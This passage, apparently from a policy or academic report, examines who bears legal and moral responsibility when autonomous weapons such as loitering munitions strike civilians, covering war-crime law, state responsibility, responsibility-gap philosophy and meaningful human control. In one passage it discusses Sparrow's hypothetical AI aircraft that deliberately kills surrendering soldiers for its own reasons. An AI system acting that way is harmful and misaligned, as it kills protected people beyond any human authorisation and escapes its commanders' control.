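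It is less clear whether the limits on duration, area and number of engagements survived. The group had already said in its 2023 report that states should limit target types, duration and the scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. On 3 September 2026, the day before the group adopted its final report, the chair described the paragraph on control measures as "in essence, in line with the language of the 2023 report", according to the United Nations transcript, so limits on duration and scope probably survived in some form. But delegates were due to negotiate the paragraph again that evening, and neither the chair's later summary nor Human Rights Watch's account mentions these limits. The cap on engagements is the least certain, since it is more specific than what the group had agreed in 2023.

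Governments may also read the surviving measures differently. Hours before the adoption, Türkiye's delegate said, according to a United Nations transcript, that one of them does not preclude autonomous functions within mission parameters a person has already authorised. She added that nothing in the text should be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. The measures create no binding limits for now. The Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reports that the November review conference gave governments two more years to develop rules and left open whether those rules will be binding.

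### Giving authority in advance

Türkiye's reading depends on the idea that a person can properly authorise an action before it happens. The Australian philosopher Kate Devitt developed this idea in *Meaningful Human Command* (2023). She asks whether people can settle the terms of a decision beforehand instead of making it in real time. Her model is the advance care directive, a document in which patients state which treatments they would accept or refuse if they later become unable to decide. The military version, which she calls an advance control directive, would let commanders deliberate slowly before they deploy the weapon. She has in mind operations that move too fast for a person to follow or too slowly for anyone to stay attentive.

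This is a good answer for a warship facing a salvo of missiles. Officers can't deliberate in 12.5 seconds, but they can spend a week beforehand deciding which speeds, heights and directions of approach justify automatic fire, and in which waters. The ship's radar can measure nearly everything those criteria depend on. The directive also leaves a record of who approved what, which would have helped investigators looking into the Patriot's over-broad criteria.

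The road is a harder case. A commander could write a directive allowing the munition to attack lorries of a certain shape between two villages while a curfew lasts. If the curfew ends early, the directive requires the attacks to stop, but the munition can't detect a curfew and will go on attacking lorries. If the two sides sign an unexpected ceasefire, the directive may not cover it. An instruction given in advance can deal with a change only if somebody anticipated it, and either the weapon can detect it or somebody can signal the weapon.

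Medical law has a rule for the second kind of case. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, an advance refusal of treatment doesn't apply if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the patient didn't anticipate the current circumstances and would have decided differently if they had. A doctor at the bedside can notice such circumstances. A munition circling by itself has nobody there to notice them, so it would carry out its instruction in the kind of case where a doctor should set the refusal aside. The analogy also fails on consent, because patients decide what happens to their own bodies, while the haulier has agreed to nothing.

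Devitt's title replaces "control" with "command". The more common demand is for meaningful human control, which means that people understand a weapon well enough, and have enough influence over it, to answer for its attacks. Command is looser. A colonel doesn't control each soldier's shots, but she gives the orders, sets their limits and answers for them. "Command" describes the role of a commander with several hundred munitions in the air better than "control" does.

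However, command over soldiers works partly because soldiers can report back and refuse. A patrol with orders to stop lorries will radio headquarters when it sees a column of refugees, and the law of war binds each of its members. A munition has no duties, and it will report something unusual only if an engineer has designed it to recognise it. A commander who uses one therefore lacks the judgement that subordinates would have added, even if the role is still called "command".

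Authority given in advance would be safer if it expired by default. The directive could list the facts it depends on, such as that the curfew is in force and the enemy brigade is still north of the river, and name the officer who must be told if any of them changes. That officer would need a way to stop the munition. The munition would also stop searching at a set time, based on how quickly those facts go out of date and not on how long its fuel lasts, or earlier if it lost its communications link. As with drones, the drawback of stopping when the link is lost is that jamming would end the search.

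## Which people and which state answer for an unlawful attack?

At noon an operator launches a loitering munition to find mobile air-defence radars, which the enemy carries on long, box-bodied lorries. The target profile describes a lorry of that shape with an antenna on the roof. The munition circles a district for four hours without finding one, then dives on a bus with a luggage rack and kills 14 passengers. The unit's commander, a major, had ordered the launch, a private company had built the munition, and army lawyers had reviewed it before it entered service.

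None of them can use the four hours as a defence. Five bodies of law might apply, each with its own test. A prosecutor could charge the operator or the major with a war crime, or charge the major as a superior who failed to stop one. The other state could demand reparation. The army could discipline its own people, and the passengers' families could sue the company.

We assume the war is between two states that have joined both Additional Protocol I and the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC). This matters because the United States and Israel, which both build weapons of this sort, have joined neither.

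### Charging someone with a war crime

A war crime consists of an act and a mental element, which is the intent, knowledge or other state of mind that the crime requires. The act is easier to attribute. Article 25 of the Rome Statute covers people who commit, order or assist a crime, so it could apply to both the operator and the major.

Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, argues that whoever attacks with the munition performs the act, even if a fault sends it to the wrong target, just as a gunner has still fired a shell that a defect throws off course. She rejects the view of a few scholars that a machine's movements can be acts in the criminal law's sense, which a defence lawyer might use to argue that the software attacked the bus. She cites a California court that convicted the driver of a Tesla that ran a red light on Autopilot and killed two people. It apparently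 made no difference that the car was steering itself, because the driver was supposed to be supervising it.

Most prosecutions would fail on the mental element. Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The ICC's Elements of Crimes, which spells out each offence, applies this requirement to the target as well as the launch, so the operator must have meant the munition to hit civilians or known that it would.

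Additional Protocol I sets a lower threshold. Article 85 makes it a war crime to attack civilians "wilfully" and cause death or serious injury. The leading judgment on that word is *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003), from the Yugoslavia tribunal's (ICTY) trial of a general over attacks on Sarajevo. The judges held that "wilfully" includes recklessness, where someone isn't certain of a result but accepts that it may happen. It does not include mere negligence, where someone never considers the result. Appeal judges confirmed this in the case of Pavle Strugar, a Yugoslav general convicted over the shelling of Dubrovnik. The Case Matrix Network reproduces the passage.

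In the Galić judgment, the judges excluded negligence but then said that the prosecution must show that the attacker "was aware or should have been aware" that the victims were civilians. "Should have been aware" is the usual language of negligence. *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), the ICTY's own digest of the case, gives the test as only "was aware". A prosecutor in the bus case would rely on the longer version, but a court would probably read it narrowly.

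*Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, SIPRI, 2022) reports that many scholars think article 30 excludes recklessness. Some would include *dolus eventualis*, a civil-law idea close to recklessness, in which a person foresees a likely result and accepts it. ICC judges rejected that reading in the Bemba case in 2009, but the argument continues. States can also set a lower threshold in their own criminal codes, so a national court could convict an operator whom the ICC would acquit for the same act.

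The Rome Statute has a separate crime of launching an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. Gaeta thinks this is the only kind of indiscriminate attack that the ICC can try without proof of an intent to hit civilians. The crime is hard to apply to the bus. The court would have to treat the launch, and not the dive, as the attack before it could weigh the expected deaths against the radars that the major hoped to destroy. The charge isn't available in a civil war, because the statute lists it only for wars between states.

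### Charging the major as a superior

Command responsibility makes superiors criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the superior must have had effective command and control over the people who committed the crime. She must also have known what they were doing or, "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known", and have failed to take the reasonable measures within her power to prevent, punish or report it.

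Article 28 makes a commander liable for crimes she "should have known" about, but only if a subordinate commits one. This limits its use for autonomous weapons, though some lawyers offer it as the answer. Suppose the operator had been telling everyone that the munition couldn't tell a bus from a radar lorry and that he didn't care. A major who took no interest in how her operators chose their launches could be liable for his crime. If he was merely careless, he committed no war crime, so she had no crime to prevent under article 28.

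One objection to treating the munition itself as the subordinate is that a subordinate's crime requires a guilty mind, which a munition doesn't have. Another is that nobody can punish a munition. The CCW's member states also agreed in 2019 that people should not anthropomorphise these weapons, which counts against the idea. In its favour, Bo and colleagues record the view that a commander's relationship with such a weapon resembles her relationship with her soldiers.

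### Claiming against the state

The other state must show that the attack was an act of the enemy state and that the attack broke a rule. Under article 4 of the International Law Commission's articles, the acts of a state's organs are acts of the state, and armed forces are organs. The operator's launch is therefore an act of his state, and would be even if he had disobeyed the major. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I requires a party to the conflict that violates the rules to pay compensation "if the case demands".

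The legal scholar Berenice Boutin doubts that this works for a weapon nobody can stop after launch, because the link between any human conduct and the breach may be too weak. She would instead treat the weapon as acting under the state's direction and control. Gaeta answers that the commission deliberately left causation out of its rules on whose acts count as the state's. Under those rules, a person's acts count if the person was performing a state function, and the operator plainly was. She also finds Boutin inconsistent, because Boutin accepts the decision to field a weapon as enough of a link when an operator has only a slim chance of stopping it. Gaeta's argument is stronger, but both conclude that the state is responsible.

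It is harder to say whether the state breached a rule. The commission's articles don't require fault, but the rule in question may. Under Additional Protocol I, civilians shall not be "the object of attack", and some lawyers read this as banning only deliberate attacks on civilians. On their reading, an honest mistake about the bus would not breach the rule. Gaeta disagrees, holding that honest and reasonable mistakes do not affect whether a state has broken the ban.

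Governments also disagree about harm caused by malfunctions. Bo and colleagues contrast the American position, that accidental harm from a malfunction isn't in itself a violation, with Switzerland's position in a 2017 paper. Switzerland argued that states remain legally responsible for unlawful acts and the resulting harm, including harm "due to malfunction or other undesired or unexpected outcomes".

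The other state usually doesn't have to win that dispute. It can claim that the major's unit failed to take feasible precautions, without proving that anyone meant to hit a bus. The main advantage of state responsibility over criminal law is that it covers carelessness. It also covers duties that apply long before the launch, such as reviewing new weapons, training troops and providing legal advisers. Other states seldom bring claims over those duties alone, because neglecting them doesn't by itself injure anyone abroad.

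A state found responsible for an unlawful attack must stop the violation, promise not to repeat it if the circumstances call for that, and make full reparation. But the claim belongs to the injured state, so victims' families depend on their government to pursue it. They can't easily sue the responsible state in their own country's courts instead, because in 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting its courts hear claims over Nazi war crimes.

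### Disciplining the soldiers, suing the company

Military discipline has the lowest threshold of the five routes. The American Manual for Courts-Martial, which Bo and colleagues quote, defines simple negligence as "the absence of due care". An operator who ignores the weapon's manual, or a major who never asks which civilian vehicles use the road, could be negligent under that definition. Outcomes range from a reprimand to a conviction for negligent homicide. However, soldiers are immune from ordinary prosecution for violence that complies with the law of war, so a homicide charge could succeed only if the attack broke that law.

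The weakness of this route is that the army investigates itself. No universal guidelines govern these investigations, and states rarely publish the details. Bo and colleagues still want more of them, particularly administrative inquiries, which establish what happened without first looking for a criminal. They expect violations involving autonomous weapons to come more often from collective failures than from one person's intent. A criminal investigator would have to ask who committed an offence, but an administrative inquiry can find that nobody told the launch crew about bus routes.

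To win against the company under ordinary product law, the families would have to show that the munition was defective and that the defect killed their relatives. In the United States, military suppliers have a strong defence. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine pilot who drowned when his helicopter crashed, the Supreme Court barred design claims against a supplier if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers that only the supplier knew about.

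A foreign civilian faces a further obstacle. In 1992 a US appeals court dismissed a suit over the Iranian airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down, including the claims against makers of the ship's Aegis system. It held that in wartime nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to people the military directs force against. Courts elsewhere might be more receptive, but victims' families would still have to prove a defect in software that both the company and the army want to keep secret.

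### Four versions of the bus attack

Suppose first that the operator knew from training that the profile also fitted buses with luggage racks. His guilt then depends on how often such buses cross the district. If one crosses every hour on average, the formula used for the civilian lorries gives a 98 per cent chance of at least one in four hours. If he launched anyway, he was almost certain that the munition would hit a bus unless a radar lorry appeared first, which comes close to meeting the test in article 30 of the Rome Statute. If one crosses only once a day, the chance is about 15 per cent. Accepting that risk may well be reckless under the Galić judgment, but it probably doesn't meet the article 30 test.

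In another version, the operator knows nothing, but the major has read a report that the munition went for the wrong vehicle on 6 of its last 120 flights, or 5 per cent. She files the report and orders the launch. Bo and colleagues ask whether a weapon that fails to identify its target 5 per cent of the time is indiscriminate, and conclude that the question arguably has no general answer. The major could argue that tired pilots do worse. Article 28 would not apply because the operator committed no crime, so a prosecutor would have to charge the major for her own order.

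Gaeta suggests that using a weapon that has already made unintended strikes could show intent. For a single launch this seems doubtful, since a wrong strike with a one-in-20 chance would hardly happen in the ordinary course of events. Over 100 launches, though, at least one wrong strike is more than 99 per cent likely. If a court treats the whole campaign as the attack, the major knew that the weapon would hit a wrong target. She could still argue that she didn't know the wrong vehicle would be civilian.

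Now suppose the profile the lawyers reviewed in March required a rotating antenna. In June the company sent an update that dropped this requirement, so the munition could also find radars that had stopped turning. Nobody showed the update to the lawyers. The operator and the major had no reason to suspect anything, and Bo and colleagues think users may assume that people earlier in the process acted in good faith.

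Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review new weapons. Bo and colleagues find some agreement that a change affecting how the law applies to a weapon calls for a new review, but no agreed way to recognise such a change. The update seems a clear case, because it removed the feature that had kept buses out of the profile. The state failed to carry out a required review, and the official who should have sent the update back to the lawyers may face discipline. The company may also be liable, since it may have departed from the specifications the army approved. Gaeta cites the American analyst Paul Scharre's warning that a software flaw is likely to recur in every identical system. If the army loaded the update onto 300 munitions, the others may also hit buses.

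Finally, suppose that the army tested the munition for years and reviewed every update, but a rare combination of low sun and wet paint made the sensor falsely detect a rotating antenna on the bus. This is a hidden fault like the one with the wet scaffolding, so no individual is guilty of anything. Whether the state is responsible depends on whether the American or the Swiss view is right.

| What went wrong | War crime | Major as a superior | State | Discipline | Company |
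|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator knew buses matched | Operator: yes if a bus was nearly certain; if it was only a risk, arguable under Additional Protocol I and doubtful at the ICC | Only if she knew or should have known of his crime | Yes | Operator | Weak claim if the army knew too |
| Major ignored the error rate | Major: arguable as recklessness, doubtful at the ICC | No, since the operator committed no crime | Yes, if the order was careless | Major | Only if the company hid the problem |
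| Update changed the profile after review | Nobody, unless someone knew the effect | No | Yes for the missed review, and probably for the strike | Whoever skipped the review | Strongest claim, though US courts may bar it |
| Unforeseeable fault | Nobody | No | Disputed | Nobody | Possible only where the law doesn't require fault |

### Where criminal law falls short

The table's war-crime column is mostly empty because carelessness is usually not a war crime. Every attacker has a duty to take precautions, but neither Additional Protocol I nor the Rome Statute makes neglecting that duty a crime. A few countries do punish some war crimes committed negligently. Even there, Bo and colleagues point out that negligence is hard to prove, because automation bias and an opaque interface may have kept the operator from noticing the risk.

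Responsibility is also harder to assign when the operator does nothing. Suppose the operator had a video link at four o'clock, saw the bus and didn't press abort. Lawyers disagree over whether failing to stop an unlawful attack amounts to committing one. The delegates who drafted the Rome Statute couldn't agree on a general rule about omissions, so the statute has none. In his doctoral thesis, *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, Saxon (2016) adds that a guilty mind may be impossible to prove once weapons work too fast for effective supervision. He thinks it would be unfair to stretch criminal law to cover this and would rely on state responsibility alongside criminal law.

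Knowledge can also be spread so widely that nobody has enough of it to be guilty. Suppose a data engineer at the company knew that the training images contained few buses, a test officer knew that luggage racks sometimes confused the sensor, and an intelligence clerk knew that the bus service had resumed on Monday. Anyone who knew all three facts and launched the weapon would have been reckless. But a criminal court judges each person by what that person knew, so it can't combine what the three knew to find one of them guilty.

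Bo and colleagues think that states could reduce this problem by writing down who must do what, and when, in developing and using these weapons. An investigator could then look up whose job it was to tell the launch crew about buses. They also want weapons to keep records, such as digital logs, because opaque software may make it impossible to tell a glitch from a wrong decision. They argue that a state should not use a weapon that prevents it from tracing what happened.

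### Decisions that move to developers

The Australian lawyer Tim McFarland, partly in work with Tim McCormack, has argued that autonomy shifts decisions from soldiers to developers. A gunner looking through a sight decides whether a vehicle is a bus. With the munition, an engineer partly made that decision months earlier by setting how closely a shape must match, and the operator decides only where and when to apply that setting. If legal responsibility follows the decision, the engineer should bear some of it.

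International criminal law makes it difficult to hold a weapon's engineers responsible, as Bo and colleagues explain. A war crime must be linked to an armed conflict, and engineers often finish their work before any war begins. Article 25 of the Rome Statute covers people who provide the means for a crime, even from far away, but only if they act "for the purpose of facilitating" it. An engineer who wanted the munition to sell, or to work well, had no such purpose. Prosecutors would also have to find the right engineer among several teams and companies.

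These obstacles are smaller when a company updates its software during a war, as in the June version of the case. The engineer then knows about the war, and the work is clearly linked to it, but the purpose requirement remains an obstacle. Gaeta thinks that programmers usually fall outside the law of war crimes, but says that courts might one day treat article 36 as binding on the individuals who develop and buy weapons. A serious failure to check a weapon's lawfulness could then be a crime. She says that nobody has yet explored this possibility properly.

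### Proposed repairs

The most modest proposal is to make recklessness enough for every war crime of unlawful attack, as it already is under the Galić judgment. This would suit autonomous weapons because the people who launch them usually know only how likely a result is. The main objection is that every attack near civilians puts them at some risk, and the law allows this if the expected harm isn't excessive. Supporters can reply that recklessness in criminal law means taking an unjustifiable risk, which lawful attacks don't involve.

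A court would then have to decide whether the risk was justified, often without knowing much about what the army expected to gain. A major who never opens the error report would also fare better under the rule than one who reads it, since not looking is usually only negligence. States could adopt the standard in their own codes fairly easily, but changing article 30 itself would take ratification by seven-eighths of the ICC's members.

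A duty to supervise machines would cover the major who doesn't look. It would apply the test of command responsibility to the weapon, making a commander liable if she should have known that the munition would hit civilians and failed to prevent it. Bo and colleagues report an argument by the lawyers Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias that a commander could be negligent for failing to install an available update that she knew would make the weapon more accurate.

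One objection is that this would make a careless officer a war criminal. Article 28 already does so, but only when somebody under her command has committed a crime. Another objection is that the commander may not control the weapon. Buchan and Tsagourias say that she keeps effective control if she can constantly monitor it, correct its instructions and abort the mission. Armies buy many of these weapons precisely because they work when jamming makes all of that impossible. Under this test, a commander becomes safer from prosecution as she gives up control. To avoid rewarding her for that, the duty would have to cover the decision to launch a weapon she couldn't supervise.

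Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, would leave criminal law unchanged. She argued in 2016 that autonomous weapons could commit serious violations without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, and that states should be liable for these violations without proof of fault (strict liability). She called them "war torts", after the branch of law that compensates people for injuries. In the bus case, the families would need to show only that the state's munition hit the bus. It wouldn't matter whether the major had read the report or whether the fault was foreseeable, and the fourth row of the table would no longer be in dispute. A state that paid for every wrong strike would also have a reason to test its weapons better.

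Crootof's first version would have given the families nothing if a shell from an ordinary gun had hit a second bus by accident. In 2022 she widened the proposal to cover civilian harm from lawful as well as unlawful acts in war, whatever the weapon. This is fairer, but it would cost states far more, and states would have to agree to it. A rich state might also come to treat the payments as the price of using a convenient weapon. The money would help the families, but it would come from taxpayers, and a major who had ignored the error rate might never have to explain why.

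## Does distance or delegation to a machine lessen moral responsibility?

Payments without proof of fault, as Crootof proposes, would help the bus passengers' families but leave open whether anyone deserves blame for the deaths. A criminal court may have to acquit everybody for lack of a guilty mind, but most people would still feel that somebody had done wrong. Some philosophers, however, think that certain machines can cause a wrong for which nobody deserves blame, which they call a responsibility gap.

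### The argument for a gap

The idea goes back to *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which covers learning machines of all kinds. Matthias holds that people are responsible only for what they control, meaning that they know the relevant facts and can choose freely between alternatives. With ordinary machines, the operating instructions show who has control. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is to blame, because everyone knows what a candle does, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame.

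Matthias then imagines a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars by radio. The signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the vehicle falls into a hole. He thinks nobody is responsible and society just bears the loss. Next he lets the vehicle steer itself and learn, by storing pictures of the ground it crosses with an estimate of how hard each stretch was to cross. It misjudges some terrain and falls into a hole without any command from the technician. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the mistake came from experience the machine gathered on Mars. Matthias adds that a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors, and that a mobile one makes them out of its creator's sight. His examples of such machines include missile targeting systems.

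He thought modern societies couldn't do without these machines and wanted morality and law to find a way to deal with the gap. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, drew a harsher conclusion about weapons. In his example, an aircraft run by a sophisticated artificial intelligence deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms. It has detected the surrender and has a reason to kill them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. Sparrow asks who should be tried for the war crime.

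He gives two reasons not to hold the programmers responsible. They may have warned the buyers that the weapon can attack the wrong targets, in which case the buyers took on the risk. And a weapon that learns will make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do.

Sparrow argues that the more freely a weapon chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to hold the commander responsible, because her orders influence what it does without determining it. He agrees that she would be responsible if the weapon were merely unpredictable. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire accepts that some shells will land off target, and is responsible for them.

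The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. An army could dock its wages, lock it up or destroy it, but Sparrow thinks none of this would be punishment unless the machine could suffer in a way that would make us feel we had wronged it if it later proved innocent. Such a machine would be a moral person, and its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, so sending it to war to spare soldiers' lives would be pointless.

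Sparrow compares the weapon to a child soldier, who can make decisions in battle but doesn't understand them well enough to be blamed for them. He also holds that a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, because killing people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin. Armies could decree that the commander is always responsible, but Sparrow thinks that would be unjust to her. He therefore thinks that armies shouldn't use such weapons.

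Matthias and Sparrow both rely on the premise that nobody is responsible for what they couldn't control. They also assume that this requires control over the machine's particular act, such as falling into this hole or bombing this column of soldiers. Most of their critics accept the premise but dispute the assumption.

Sparrow's argument also covers fewer weapons than people often suppose. He says that existing weapons, including "fire and forget" systems that pursue a target by themselves, raise no new ethical problem of this kind. The Pentagon's much broader definition of autonomous weapons also covers a radar-hunting drone with a fixed library of signals, which is nothing like Sparrow's machine with reasons of its own. Gaeta cites a 2023 article in which the philosopher Nathan Wood warns that autonomous weapons differ too much in their technology for general claims about responsibility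 gaps.

### Blame for taking the risk

A commander who can't control where a weapon strikes can usually still decide whether to launch it. Miller (2025) argues that politicians and commanders who deploy a weapon they knew or should have known was unpredictable are morally responsible for the unjust harm it does. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility.

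Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, works this out most carefully. He counts a commander as controlling an outcome if she could give an order that meets two conditions:

- if she gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations;
- if she didn't give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

Suppose a commander orders a reliable drone to bomb a particular compound at nine o'clock. She controls whether the compound is bombed. Now suppose she instead orders the drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. It hits a certain lorry, but in similar situations it would have hit a different lorry or found nothing, so she doesn't control whether that lorry is hit. She does control a broader outcome, that the drone is on patrol and might hit something, because without her order there would be no patrol. Himmelreich argues that this is enough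 control for her to be responsible for imposing the risk.

His broader outcome covers everything the drone might do, including nothing, so controlling it means little more than controlling the launch. This is a weak form of control, but it is the right one to examine because the launch puts other people in danger.

He illustrates the point with a killer who has two captives and a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer switches it on, and the first captive dies. The killer had no control over which captive died, but nobody would excuse him on that ground.

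Himmelreich also shows that the gap depends on a puzzle with several solutions. Three claims can't all be true: the commander doesn't control the particular strike, responsibility requires control, and the commander is responsible for the particular strike. He rejects the third and says that she is responsible for the gamble instead. Other philosophers use a weaker notion of control, under which she does control the strike. Still others allow responsibility without control, as with a drunk driver who is unconscious at the moment of the crash but was in control when he chose to drink. Each position avoids the gap, at least as far as it depends on control.

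Suppose two majors each launch a munition that has a 5 per cent chance of hitting the wrong vehicle, with the same information and the same military need. The first destroys a radar and the second kills a busload of people. Himmelreich's choice implies that both majors are responsible for taking the same risk, though most people would blame the second one more. He seems right that the two decisions were equally bad. But the second major also owes the families an explanation and perhaps an apology, and Himmelreich leaves room for this.

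His argument also answers a footnote in which Matthias concedes that an engineer might know that 97 per cent of learning lifts run close to their best performance. Matthias thinks this knowledge doesn't help with responsibility, because it guarantees nothing about a particular lift. Matthias is right that there is no guarantee, but we blame people for dangerous driving on the basis of the same kind of general knowledge, even though no driver knows which corner will have a child behind it.

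Himmelreich's reply deals only with control, and it is slightly weakened because responsibility normally requires knowledge too. It doesn't cover the rare hidden fault in a well-tested weapon, but Sparrow himself accepts that accidents in war sometimes leave nobody to blame. He objects to weapons for which this is typical. The hard case is a weapon that everyone reasonably believes to be predictable but that keeps doing terrible things nobody foresaw, though after the first few incidents that belief would no longer be reasonable.

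Someone can reject the responsibility gap and still oppose autonomous weapons. Miller wants to prohibit weapons with nobody on the loop, mainly because a machine can only follow physical stand-ins for moral rules, such as the colour of a uniform. Leveringhaus (2022) examines common objections, including the responsibility gap, and argues that some of them don't distinguish these weapons from older ones and that the real problem is unpredictability. Sparrow's position has also shifted. In *Robots and respect* (2016) he set out to show that the case for autonomous targeting is stronger in some settings than critics had allowed, but he still defended the intuition that it is wrong.

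### Commanders, soldiers and dogs

Armies already hold officers responsible for subordinates who think for themselves. A US Army regulation quoted by Himmelreich makes commanders responsible for "everything their command does or fails to do". Marcus Schulzke uses this practice to reply to Sparrow in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013). The military hierarchy limits what soldiers may decide and divides responsibility among the people who set the limits. Schulzke argues that if an army treats an autonomous weapon as one more agent in that hierarchy, the weapon's makers and its military and civilian superiors can share responsibility for what it does.

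The comparison with soldiers helps explain a commander's responsibility, but only up to a point. When a soldier murders a prisoner, the soldier is guilty, and the officer is also responsible for any bad orders or poor discipline. If the soldier weren't guilty, the officer's share of the responsibility wouldn't automatically grow to make up for it. Sparrow's child soldiers are therefore a closer comparison than adult ones.

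Child soldiers don't really support his conclusion. Few people think that a warlord who sends a ten-year-old to fight escapes blame because the child made the decisions. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, of enlisting, conscripting and using children under 15 to fight. His guilt didn't depend on which victims the children chose. Someone who sends out an agent that can't bear blame for its choices seems to deserve more of the blame.

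Deane Baker, in his book *Should We Ban Killer Robots?*, compares the user of an autonomous weapon to the owner of a dog. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military ethics and AI, uses the comparison to explain how someone can stay responsible without direct control. The dog has a will of its own, but the owner chose to let it off the lead. The comparison works as long as owners know roughly how dogs behave, and users don't have that experience with a new kind of weapon.

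Some of the remaining disagreement comes from treating responsibility as a single thing. Himmelreich describes a mountain-rescue commander who orders a risky attempt to save an injured climber. The attempt fails, and the climber and a ranger die. If the risk was worth taking, the commander isn't to blame, but she is still answerable, meaning that she has to explain why she took it. Apart from a pure accident of testing and design, it is hard to think of a launch for which nobody would be answerable, though there can be launches for which nobody is to blame.

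Investigators may also not know whom to blame, because the records are poor or too many people were involved. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* separates this lack of knowledge from cases where the wrong party has control. Better logs can supply the missing knowledge, but if the person with the duty has no means of carrying it out, the army has to change who controls what. Wood (2024) is optimistic about both problems, arguing that in almost all cases some person is plainly responsible for deciding to deploy the weapon and for everything that follows.

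### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions a system must meet for people to stay responsible for it. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Tracing requires that an outcome can always be followed back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation who understands both what the system can do and that others may rightly blame her for its effects.

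Neither condition requires anyone to press a button or to be watching. So a person can approve every strike and still fail to meet the conditions if she has no idea how the software picks its targets.

Suppose a lieutenant sets up an automatic gun beside a river at noon on Monday. She expects the enemy to cross, so its target profile is any boat heading quickly for the near bank. She switches it on and leaves. At noon on Tuesday, it kills two fishermen racing home ahead of a storm.

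Tracing starts with the lieutenant. If her training covered the gun's inability to tell a fishing boat from an assault boat, and she knew that people fished there, the outcome traces to her, and the 24 hours make no difference. If the army told her only that the gun was 98 per cent accurate, and the tests had taken place on a river closed to civilians, she didn't understand what the gun could do, and tracing moves on to whoever wrote her instructions. If no one in the chain understood the gun, the condition fails, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would say that the gun was not under meaningful human control. They mean tracing as a requirement to meet before the army uses the weapon, and it can't guarantee that there will be someone to blame afterwards.

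A day's delay, unlike a delay of seconds, leaves time for command to change. On Monday evening the lieutenant's unit may rotate out and a captain may take over the riverbank. If the captain learns that the gun is live and leaves it on, responsibility for the deaths can be traced to him as well. If nobody told him, it can be traced to the people who ran the handover. The longer a weapon runs, the more people could have switched it off, so an army that wants to keep tracing possible has to record who is in charge of the weapon at each hour.

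The gun also fails the tracking condition, because the lieutenant's reason for firing on boats was to stop an attack, and that reason didn't apply to the fishermen. A gun that met the condition would not have fired on them, but this would be difficult to achieve with present software.

Wood (2026) thinks that tracking is too strict a requirement. He imagines an office thermostat that learns to keep him comfortable. One day he wears a thick sweater, so it cools the room, and a visiting colleague with a medical condition could fall ill. The thermostat has no information about his moral reasons, but it is still under his control, and he is at fault for forgetting his visitor. Wood argues that soldiers can likewise control a weapon that nobody can reach after launch, if they fix its targets and limits beforehand and so make it an extension of their own will. He contrasts such weapons with ones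 to which people hand over the act of willing itself. He assumes throughout that states and armies act in good faith.

The thermostat example shows that somebody can control a thing and still use it badly. But limits set beforehand, like Devitt's advance directives, may not cover what nobody foresaw, and the fishermen died because the lieutenant hadn't foreseen them. Himmelreich says that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make moral demands on the machine, while he makes them on the commander, whose order has to make the difference. For today's weapons it seems wiser to make the demands on the commander, since she can meet them or decline to launch.

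Outcomes are harder to trace when software has shaped the commander's picture of the battlefield. In 2007 Sparrow worried about fighter pilots who act on icons that a computer has labelled friend or foe. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, extends this worry to agents built on large language models. In her example, a commander tells an agent that there may be a hostage on one of several lorries and asks it to work out which. The agent decides which sensors to consult, how to settle conflicts between them and when it has enough evidence. Whoever orders the strike on the other lorries may understand the missile perfectly but know nothing about how the agent judged which lorry held the hostage. Davidovic concludes that armies can't justifiably use some agents of this kind in lethal operations for the foreseeable future, although she considers a ban unrealistic.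 The US Department of Defense's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents in battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

### The moral crumple zone

An army that feared a responsibility gap could formally close it by having an officer sign for each weapon. But the officer might then take the blame for things she couldn't have prevented. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, the human operator takes the blame, which protects the technical system and the organisation behind it.

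Elish's cases come from civilian life. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, much of the blame fell on the operators, although the control room had given them misleading information. In 2009 an Air France airliner crashed into the Atlantic after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Accounts of the crash focused on the pilots' errors. Elish also points to the automation, which had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them when the sensors failed.

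Air-defence crews are in a similar position, as is anyone who must approve a machine's suggestions quickly, because automation bias makes them likely to err. *Humanity in war*, an article on regulating autonomous weapons, warns that the law may either hold nobody accountable or blame users who had little influence on the outcome.

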